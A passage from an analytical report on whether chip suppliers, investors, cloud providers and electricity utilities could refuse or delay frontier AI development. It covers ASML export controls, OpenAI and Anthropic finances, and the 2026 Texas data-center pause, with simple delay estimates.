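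Dylan thinks the Dutch gained less than these facts suggest. The US would not have imposed its own controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch revoked the licenses. Former officials said that the US could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". When asked why it had held back, they mostly cited Biden's commitment to alliances. Some had also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

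The interviews are good evidence of what the officials remember weighing, though people who served on the stronger side may be slow to admit that the weaker side constrained them. The interviews are less direct evidence about a European veto, because the Dutch were trying to keep selling to China and never threatened to cut off the US or its suppliers. The officials thought such a threat would not have been believable.

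From the case, Dylan derives three conditions that a medium-sized power must meet to have real leverage:

1. It controls something that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the country that refuses.
3. The country can withstand escalation, in the same industry or in others such as finance and security, for long enough to matter.

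The Netherlands meets the first condition, but Dylan doubts that it meets the others, since cutting off EUV machines would devastate ASML and the US could escalate further. The second condition may be too strict, though, for a government that wants to halt AI rather than win a concession from Washington. Such a government could accept a loss larger than America's if it thought the danger was great enough, and retaliation that closed ASML would also stop the supply of EUV machines.

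Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* disagrees with Dylan and argues that the Dutch hold the most important lever. It argues that they gave up billions in sales because they trusted the US as a partner, and that American trade policy is eroding this trust. *The Limits of Leverage*, by guywj, is closer to Dylan's view, but adds that if a government uses its companies as weapons, founders may, in the longer term, start their next companies elsewhere.

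A dispute in 2026 has given the Dutch another chance to use ASML as leverage. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they failed to, Casteels explains, Washington would extend its control to any machine with even one American component. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that parliament wrote to Congress in early December while the prime minister sought European support. These are diplomatic protests in defense of ASML's sales. Casteels sees the decision to send lobbyists to Washington, instead of applying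 pressure, as a sign that Washington has the leverage.

### Why installed chips keep running

Even a successful ban on exports of EUV machines would affect AI developers slowly, because chipmakers could keep adding to the world's stock of chips with the machines they already have. If chipmakers themselves stopped selling chips, that stock would stop growing but remain in use.

Suppose that the world's AI computing capacity S grows by a factor g each year, and that new lithography machines account for all the growth in chip output. At the moment of the ban, chipmakers are adding capacity at a rate of S·ln g a year. If output stays at that level, capacity after t years is S·(1 + t·ln g), and it trails the old trend by

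t − ln(1 + t·ln g) / ln g

years. With g = 2.5, the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers, the two kinds of refusal have these effects:

| Time since the refusal | Old trend | No new machines: capacity | No new machines: delay | No new chips: capacity | No new chips: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 S | 1.9 S | 3 months | S | 12 months |
| 2 years | 6.3 S | 2.8 S | 10 months | S | 24 months |
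| 3 years | 15.6 S | 3.7 S | 19 months | S | 36 months |

The delay from withholding machines would probably be shorter in practice. Chipmakers could give AI processors some of the factory time they now use for phones, and designers could get more computing out of each wafer. On the other hand, the table assumes that the old machines keep working.

If that assumption holds, ASML could also refuse by withdrawing its staff and spare parts. Its engineers work alongside customers' machines, and Dylan notes that some repairs depend on skills learned only through experience. Without this support, output could fall rather than just stop growing. The MATCH Act would test this in China, because it would end servicing there as well as sales. Critics quoted in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) object that Chinese companies might take the machines apart, modify them and copy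 them.

A chipmaker has much less leverage over a developer once the developer owns the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals for AI chips that would stop working unless someone regularly renewed a digital license. The chipmaker or a government could then refuse to renew the license long after the sale. But these designs still need research, and new chips would take years to replace those already in use.

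### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms also weaken a refusal over time, since they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a capability takes 100,000 chips to develop today and a refusal limits a developer to 1,000. The developer could reach that capability after about 4.2 years at the slow end of the range, or about 13 months at the fast end.

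The developer would still trail the frontier, because companies with more chips can use the same algorithms. Falling computing requirements therefore mainly defeat refusals meant to permanently deny someone a particular capability, and do less to undermine those meant to keep a developer behind its rivals.

A refusal that stopped all chip sales would slow frontier progress but not stop it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If that is right, and compute had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, progress without new chips would continue at about 55 percent of its former pace on the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress and about 82 percent on the highest. Both figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without new chips, so the real slowdown could be larger.

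Barnett, who works at an institute that favors halting AI development, considers new chips, which come from a few factories, much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. He therefore thinks that refusing to cooperate would do little to stop people from using a dangerous model once it exists.

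### Chinese chipmaking as a substitute

China has been looking for substitutes for EUV machines since it lost access to them in 2019. Its chipmakers turned to DUV machines, and IO+ reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026 and that more than 300 are now running in China. By exposing each wafer several times, Chinese engineers can print finer circuits than the machines would otherwise allow. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way, which costs more than EUV production and yields fewer working chips.

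Chinese-made chips are a real but inferior substitute for Chinese developers. Akimitsu cites a sample of frontier models in which Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models of 2025 and American organizations released 68. This count doesn't measure how capable the models are or show which chips trained them, but it makes it hard to argue that the loss of EUV machines has shut China out. American developers would get much less help from Chinese factories if TSMC refused to supply them, because they would be competing with Chinese customers for scarce chips that perform worse.

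Chinese chip production also still depends partly on ASML, because it uses imported DUV machines that need parts and maintenance. The longer foreign governments restrict those machines, the more reason China has to develop its own. A refusal to supply may therefore be effective for some years but lead to a second supply chain that ASML and TSMC don't control.

China can also refuse supplies. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu reports that prices outside China then rose sharply. He argues that such an input makes up so little of a finished product's cost that a higher price barely matters, and that the danger is losing the supply altogether. Other countries could eventually produce more gallium, since it occurs in aluminum ores and China's dominance comes from its refineries.

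### Refusals on safety grounds

Governments ordered all of these refusals for reasons of national security, trade or retaliation. None came from a chip supplier's concern about AI safety, and the companies generally tried to keep selling. ASML used its temporary licenses to ship 37 DUV machines to China in October and November 2023. IO+ reports that Nvidia won permission to sell advanced chips to China by giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. There is no prominent example of ASML, TSMC or Nvidia making a sale conditional on how a developer tests its models or guards against losing control of them.

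The suppliers have strong financial reasons not to try. Quell reports that demand for AI helped ASML reach record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

The structure of the supply chain would make it hard for even a willing supplier to refuse only certain AI developers. Zeiss and ASML have the strongest monopolies but don't deal directly with AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers, whose factories also produce processors for phones and laptops, so it could not easily cut off one reckless developer without harming many other customers. Nvidia knows who is buying its AI chips and could demand safety measures as a condition of sale, but it is the supplier that a large developer can most easily replace.

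## Investors, lenders and cloud providers

Google and Meta can cover much of the cost of chips and data centers from their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to draw on, so they must keep raising money from outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges that "substantially all of our revenue" comes from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

This contrast has weakened as costs have risen. By autumn 2026, Google and Meta were also seeking outside money, and Meta hoped to sell up to $95 billion of new shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If investors turned Meta down, it could still build more slowly and keep training models with its advertising income. OpenAI, by contrast, spends about twice what it earns. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports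 from investor documents that it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs with revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

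In November 2026, Anthropic became the first stand-alone frontier developer to list its shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $91.6 billion, plus $26.0 billion from a private share sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. As a result, several companies that could refuse to supply Anthropic with chips or memory now own part of it.

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 and has had trouble with a private funding round. It sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By early November it had received $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. CNBC's sources later put the total at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25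 трлн*.

Anthropic's figures come mostly from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where false statements carry legal penalties. OpenAI's come mostly from leaks, which can be misleading. In late September, reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $70 billion. The actual figure was about $50 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), and OpenAI's finance chief later confirmed the lower number. The table also draws on HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

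| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (investor documents, Jin) | $16.96 billion (company filing, Financial Express) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion, adjusted (investor documents, Jin) | $567 million (company filing, Financial Express) |
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources, Freedom Bunker) | $81 billion at the end of October (company filing, HeadTopics) |
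| Money raised in November | $11 billion to $15 billion (unnamed sources, Hindustan Times and Interfax-Ukraine) | About $117.6 billion (company statement, Anthropic) |
| Planned or promised spending | About $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade (press estimate, Freedom Bunker) | $900.9 billion, much of it stretching to 2045 (company filing, Observer) |

### What a financier can refuse

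An investor can decline to join a new funding round or withhold part of the money it promised. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion but made $35 billion of it subject to future conditions, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Google has promised Anthropic a further $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets.

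A lender can refuse a loan, charge more for it, or demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the terms. Developers have partly avoided these constraints by relying on another company's credit. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which designs chips, guaranteed most of the debt, and in October it announced another such deal worth $63 billion. Lenders who rely on Broadcom's guarantee have less reason to worry about Anthropic's finances, so a refusal by Broadcom could matter more than a refusal by any one bank.

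Guarantors sometimes reduce their commitments. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia proposed to guarantee the financing of an OpenAI data center in Ohio, then reduced its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

Shareholders can also sell their shares, but this takes no money from the developer, because the buyer pays the seller. A lower share price hurts the developer when it next issues shares, since it must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. For companies this valuable, the effect is small. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would give the new investors 20/(1,250 + 20), or about 1.6 percent of the company. At half that valuation, it would give them 3.1 percent. Investors who want to restrain a developer can therefore do more by refusing it new money than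 by selling their shares.

### Why one refusal seldom stops the money

Even refusing new money achieves little if other investors provide it. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. On paper, they could have withdrawn about 85 percent of the orders and Anthropic would still have sold every share. The real margin was probably smaller, because investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

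OpenAI's funding round shows that investors do refuse. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relays a Financial Times report that some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Their concerns included heavy infrastructure spending and possible new obstacles to building data centers. Others still took part, including SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic raised about eight times as much as OpenAI in the same month, so the refusals made OpenAI's position harder but did not cut off money for frontier development.

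A loss of confidence in the whole industry would be more serious. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. Because of these overlapping ties, the International Monetary Fund fears that disappointing profits from AI could simultaneously lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and deprive suppliers of promised revenue. Google and Meta could keep going longest, since their other businesses would still bring in money.

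Money that investors have already committed also reduces the effect of a refusal. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion, OpenAI's March round came to $87 billion, enough to cover two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though equipment purchases would use it up faster.

### What a failed round would cut

Suppose OpenAI had set aside its earlier money for equipment and was relying on a new $30 billion round to help pay for the next year's operations. At the third-quarter rate of $20.9 billion, it would spend $83.6 billion over the year. If the whole round failed and nothing replaced it, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by $30 billion, or 36 percent.

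The company would probably cut training and research more deeply than the computers that serve paying customers, because shutting those down would reduce revenue and worsen the shortfall. If training and research made up half of all spending, an assumption for this example, they would have to shrink by 72 percent to absorb the whole cut.

The table converts these cuts into delays using the formula from the discussion of vetoes, assuming that training capacity falls in proportion to spending and then resumes growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. A $15 billion shortfall is roughly what OpenAI faced in mid-November relative to its original target.

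| Shortfall | Cut if spread over all spending | Delay | Cut if training and research absorb it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 18 percent | 2.6 months | 36 percent | 5.8 months |
| $30 billion | 36 percent | 5.8 months | 72 percent | 17 months |

OpenAI could reduce these delays by drawing on its bank credit line, accepting a lower valuation or postponing orders. The credit line was about $4.7 billion and had not been used by March, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. OpenAI's plans are also not fixed. It told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, but a July presentation gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

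A setback at OpenAI might not delay the frontier at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model then available. If that was right, such a setback would not have affected the leading developer.

Anthropic could have survived a failed listing for some time. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the $70.7 billion its commitments required in the year to September 2027, though it also had salaries and other costs to pay. Payments due after that are riskier. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth of demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

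These compute commitments also push Anthropic to grow. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them, although many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A developer in that position has less freedom to slow down for safety, even if its managers want to.

### What a cloud provider can refuse

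A cloud provider's refusal can take effect much faster than an investor's, because a training run stops as soon as the provider shuts off the machines. However, the provider's contracts may not allow it to do that. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. In return, the providers have agreed to supply computing power, and one that simply changed its mind could owe damages.

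Some contracts are easier to leave, such as Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Under the terms disclosed in May 2026, either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC. The companies have since amended and expanded their arrangements. Anthropic now expects to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the notice period still applies, SpaceXAI could withdraw a large amount of a competitor's computing power within three months, but it would lose about $37 billion a year in revenue.

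Cloud providers can also suspend customers who break their rules. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in January 2021 over violent posts, and a federal judge declined to order it to restore the service. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Suspending a frontier developer over unsafe training would cost a provider far more, and the provider would first have to learn what was happening in the training run.

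Large developers protect themselves by using several providers. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. If each supplied a fifth of OpenAI's capacity and one withdrew, the formula gives a delay of about three months. The delay could be longer because machines are not fully interchangeable. For example, OpenAI has agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and engineers would have to adapt software written for those chips before it could run elsewhere.

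Developers that build their own data centers no longer depend on a cloud provider, but they need more money at the start and therefore depend more on investors and lenders. When developers rent, the provider bears the financial risk of building. Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, has warned its shareholders that the investment may never pay off, according to ServerNews' *Oracle признала, что может прогореть на ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Oracle has spent the money, so it needs OpenAI to remain a customer and keep paying.

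A cloud provider that owns shares in its customer has a second reason not to cut it off. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. Suppose a provider owns a tenth of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If cutting off the developer reduced the developer's value by a fifth, the provider would lose $30 billion on its shares, as well as the rent the developer pays. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also earn fees from selling Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

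The same companies compete with Anthropic, which may give them a reason to treat it badly. Anthropic warns in its filing that they could favor their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A cloud provider that did this would weaken Anthropic but might use the freed capacity to advance its own AI.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

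If cloud providers have little reason to police developers, governments could require them to. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) set out how in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposes that providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They would have four roles:

- As securers, they would protect AI models and the machines that run them from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they would collect information about large customers and make it available to the government.
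- As verifiers, they would check whether what a developer says about its computing use is true.
- As enforcers, they would limit or end access for a customer who broke the rules.

Cloud providers already know who pays them, how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They can use this information to identify customers who might be training a frontier model without reading the customers' data. These records are much less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. A developer could divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. Developers with their own data centers would need separate rules.

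In January 2024, the US Commerce Department took up part of this idea, proposing to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the proposal stalled. It covered only foreign customers, so it would not have given cloud providers new power over American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

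### The conditions investors set

Investors have used their leverage to push a frontier developer to change its basic structure. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, investors gained the right to withdraw their money if it did not complete a planned conversion to a for-profit company within two years, according to Insider.gr's *OpenAI*. This change would make investing in the company more attractive. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, and its business became a public benefit corporation under the formal control of a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI was also under other pressures, so the investors' condition may not have been decisive.

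At listed companies, shareholders can put resolutions to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so managers may ignore even those that pass. In February 2024, the American labor federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted, and about 37.5 percent of votes supported the request. In December 2024, about 36 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of using outside data to train AI. Both resolutions failed. Neither asked for a limit on training, so the votes are weak evidence of how many shareholders would support one.

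Founders control most of the votes at several of the most important developers, so winning over other shareholders would not be enough. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold one at Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, whatever share of the company they own. Anthropic's shares meant mainly for strategic partners, such as those Google and Nvidia bought in the private sale, generally carry no vote.

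A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their duties include balancing profit against the company's public mission. They are better placed than investors to demand caution, although thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule them.

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors, and Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development two months before the listing. Demand for the shares nevertheless remained strong. Investors may have been willing to accept some restraint, or they may have doubted there would be much. According to thezvi, the filing makes clear that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier development on its own.

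## Electricity utilities and grid operators

A developer that has raised the money for a data center still needs electricity to run it. A utility owns the local wires and bills the customer, while a grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network and keeps supply equal to demand from second to second. State regulators set most of the terms on which utilities serve customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states.

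### From application to connection

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer states the site, the power it needs and the date, and pays a fee | The utility or grid operator can reject an incomplete request or one without proof of a site |
| Study | Engineers simulate the network with the new customer to see whether lines would overload | The grid operator can find that the network can't carry the load yet |
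| Queue | The project waits for its study and for a share of the available power | The grid operator sets the order, under published rules |
| Network upgrades | The utility builds new lines and substations | Equipment makers, landowners and permit offices can all hold up the work |
| Tariff and contract | The developer accepts the tariff, a published list of prices and conditions | The regulator can approve larger deposits or stricter conditions |
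| Connection | The utility switches the site on | The grid operator can withhold final approval until the site passes its tests |

Texas has made several of these steps stricter. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026), a column generally sympathetic to the building boom. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), serves about 90 percent of its demand.

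In June 2026 Texas's Public Utility Commission approved Batch Zero, a process for grid connection requests of 75 megawatts or more, according to Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. The process uses study fees and financial commitments to weed out speculative projects. ERCOT decides whether to accept a project's earlier studies as sufficient, study it in this batch, or leave it for a later one. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20 percent of its remaining financial security.

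Utilities have less freedom to refuse a customer than most suppliers do. An American utility typically has a monopoly in its area and, in exchange, a duty to serve every customer there who accepts the published terms. It may demand a deposit, charge a developer for a new substation, or say that the lines can't carry the load before 2030, but it may not refuse service on the grounds that its managers think frontier AI is dangerous. By the test set out earlier, a utility usually lacks the legal authority for a veto, although it can cause long delays. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a utility is overloaded or just reluctant, since they depend on engineering studies that the utility or grid operator carries out.

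### Federal rules for very large customers

Federal law requires the terms of interstate transmission to be just and reasonable, and forbids undue discrimination between customers. On June 18, 2026, FERC opened proceedings involving all six regional grid operators under its authority, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation*. FERC provisionally found that their rules dealt inadequately with very large customers. It told each operator to defend its rules or propose better ones, and did not adopt a single national tariff.

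Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* describes what FERC wanted from one of the six operators, which covers much of the Midwest. The operator had 60 days to answer concerns about slow or unclear studies, who pays for upgrades, and the lack of a flexible service for customers willing to limit their use of the network. Such a service could let a data center connect before the utility finishes new lines, if the data center agrees to draw less power when the network is strained.

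FERC had already given a similar order to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that PJM must offer new kinds of service for data centers connected directly to a power plant, if the customer can limit how much power it takes from the grid.

FERC has also rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail the supply of large customers that didn't have matching new generation. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC may therefore override a grid operator that wants to put data centers behind other customers, even when power is short. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways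 from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### The Texas pause

FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within one state, so Texas could go further. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data center seeking a connection and to let none proceed until the audit was finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) put the queue at more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. Texas's record demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) counted more than 1,800 projects.

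The power requested for data centers in the queue would supply about 450 sites the size of Colossus 2, so most of that demand can't be real. A developer that needs one gigawatt and applies for it at five sites adds five gigawatts to the queue. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, had already said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Rejecting a project that would never have been built doesn't delay any computing.

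The audit covered each developer's public subsidies, power and water use, effects on neighbors, and owners, but not what the developer planned to train or how it would keep its models safe. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* objects that the order lists what officials must collect but not what counts as passing. This gave the agencies wide discretion, and a developer could answer every question without knowing whether its answers were good enough.

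The order was limited in scope. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) advised clients that it was not a moratorium on development. ERCOT expected the audit to take several months but less than nine, and did not ask to move the April 9, 2027, deadline for the Batch Zero results. Requests under 25 megawatts were unaffected, and Texas Standard reported that the pause applied mostly to about 300 large projects. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might also not apply to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region.

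Sites that generated all their own power were also exempt because they needed no grid connection. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* called private gas generators a remaining workaround.

Abbott partly closed that gap on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects. Gas generators need air permits, so this order covered developers the first one had missed. Enforcement was uneven. Kern reports that two campaign groups found that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centers, though Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits. The groups also noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency said it suspended them and then shut down its electronic filing system so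 staff could review applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The permit pause lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on a moratorium and a freeze on the electricity rates that were angering residents. On November 16 the agency resumed normal reviews because ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. By then, 93 percent of 465 projects had replied, but ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until December 10. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

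Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and has promised to keep projects paused until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes an environmental policy expert who thinks she can largely extend the pause on her own authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks would need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. But the Senate may not strongly resist new rules. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, a blog post, reports that 15 senators have jointly sponsored a bill on data centers' cooling, water, grid use and tax breaks. That is close to half of the chamber, though the post counts it as a majority. The same post says Hinojosa doubts she can stop projects that already have approval.

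The pause has had little visible effect on frontier developers so far. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had six of its eight buildings by September 10, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, while both pauses were in force. A halt on new approvals mostly affects sites that would open years later. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts, its effect will depend on how many of those sites developers can move to other states.

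### Shortage or refusal

The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 may be delayed. If computing capacity was due to grow by a factor of 2.5 over the year and that share of the new capacity was not ready by the end of the year, total capacity would be 18 to 30 percent below plan. The formula used earlier converts that shortfall into a delay of 2.6 to 4.7 months relative to the schedules companies announced. Measured growth trends already include the usual delays because they count only machines that have opened.

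A late building may be waiting for a transformer, a power line, a construction crew or an official's decision, so the estimate doesn't measure refusals. A useful test for a refusal is whether whoever is holding up the project could end the delay by signing a form. Abbott could have lifted his pause in a day, but he couldn't have supplied the power lines that projects in the queue needed.

In Texas, the shortage of grid capacity looks like a bigger obstacle than the pause in approvals. E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* reports that projects in Batch Zero, the first batch, could get most of the power available on the grid until 2032, and that later projects may wait years for new transmission lines. The audit behind the pause was supposed to take less than nine months. A nine-month pause may not delay those later projects at all, because the utility needs longer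 than that to build the lines.

A shortage of electricity nevertheless gives grid operators some influence over developers. The duty to serve leaves operators little to decide when electricity is plentiful, but when it is scarce, someone has to choose who connects first, and the developer that connects last may lose years even though no one refused it. ERCOT makes this choice by sorting projects into three classes. The sorting rules concern readiness and available electricity, but a legislature could add other conditions, such as an independent safety audit of the developer. Scarcity in other regions would also make a state's refusal more effective, since the developer would have fewer places to go.

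### Generating power on site

The main substitute for a grid connection is a power plant beside the data center, usually one that burns natural gas. xAI used trailer-mounted gas turbines to open Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power the company wanted. By spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 turbines from the air, none of which had an air permit. Local officials held that temporary turbines didn't need one for the first 364 days.

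In June 2025 the law center and the civil rights group NAACP announced that they intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. The next month the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and opponents appealed. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, under a different regulator, and faced further legal threats there. The challenges exposed xAI to some legal risk, but an air regulator with the authority to refuse didn't use it in time, and xAI had its computers running long before the objectors could get a ruling.

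A private power plant also needs spare capacity to cover breakdowns. Suppose a one-gigawatt site uses turbines of 50 megawatts each, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 20 turbines, the site has full power only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). With 25, it has full power about 99.9 percent of the time, but the developer has to buy a quarter more turbines. A grid spreads that risk over hundreds of plants, which is one reason developers that generate their own power often still want a connection as backup.

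The expense is unlikely to deter them. Twenty-five such turbines would cost about $3.1 billion if gas plants cost $2,500 per kilowatt, which is near the upper end of American estimates from 2025. The top rent in Anthropic's original deal with xAI was $15 billion a year. At that rate, the extra rent from opening ten weeks earlier could cover most of the plant's cost, excluding fuel.

The wait for turbines is the greater problem. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 many buyers faced a wait of several years. Smaller turbines and gas engines arrive sooner but generally use more fuel per unit of electricity. A developer that leaves the grid therefore depends on turbine makers instead of a utility, and unlike a utility, they have no duty to serve it. It also needs a gas pipeline and an air permit.

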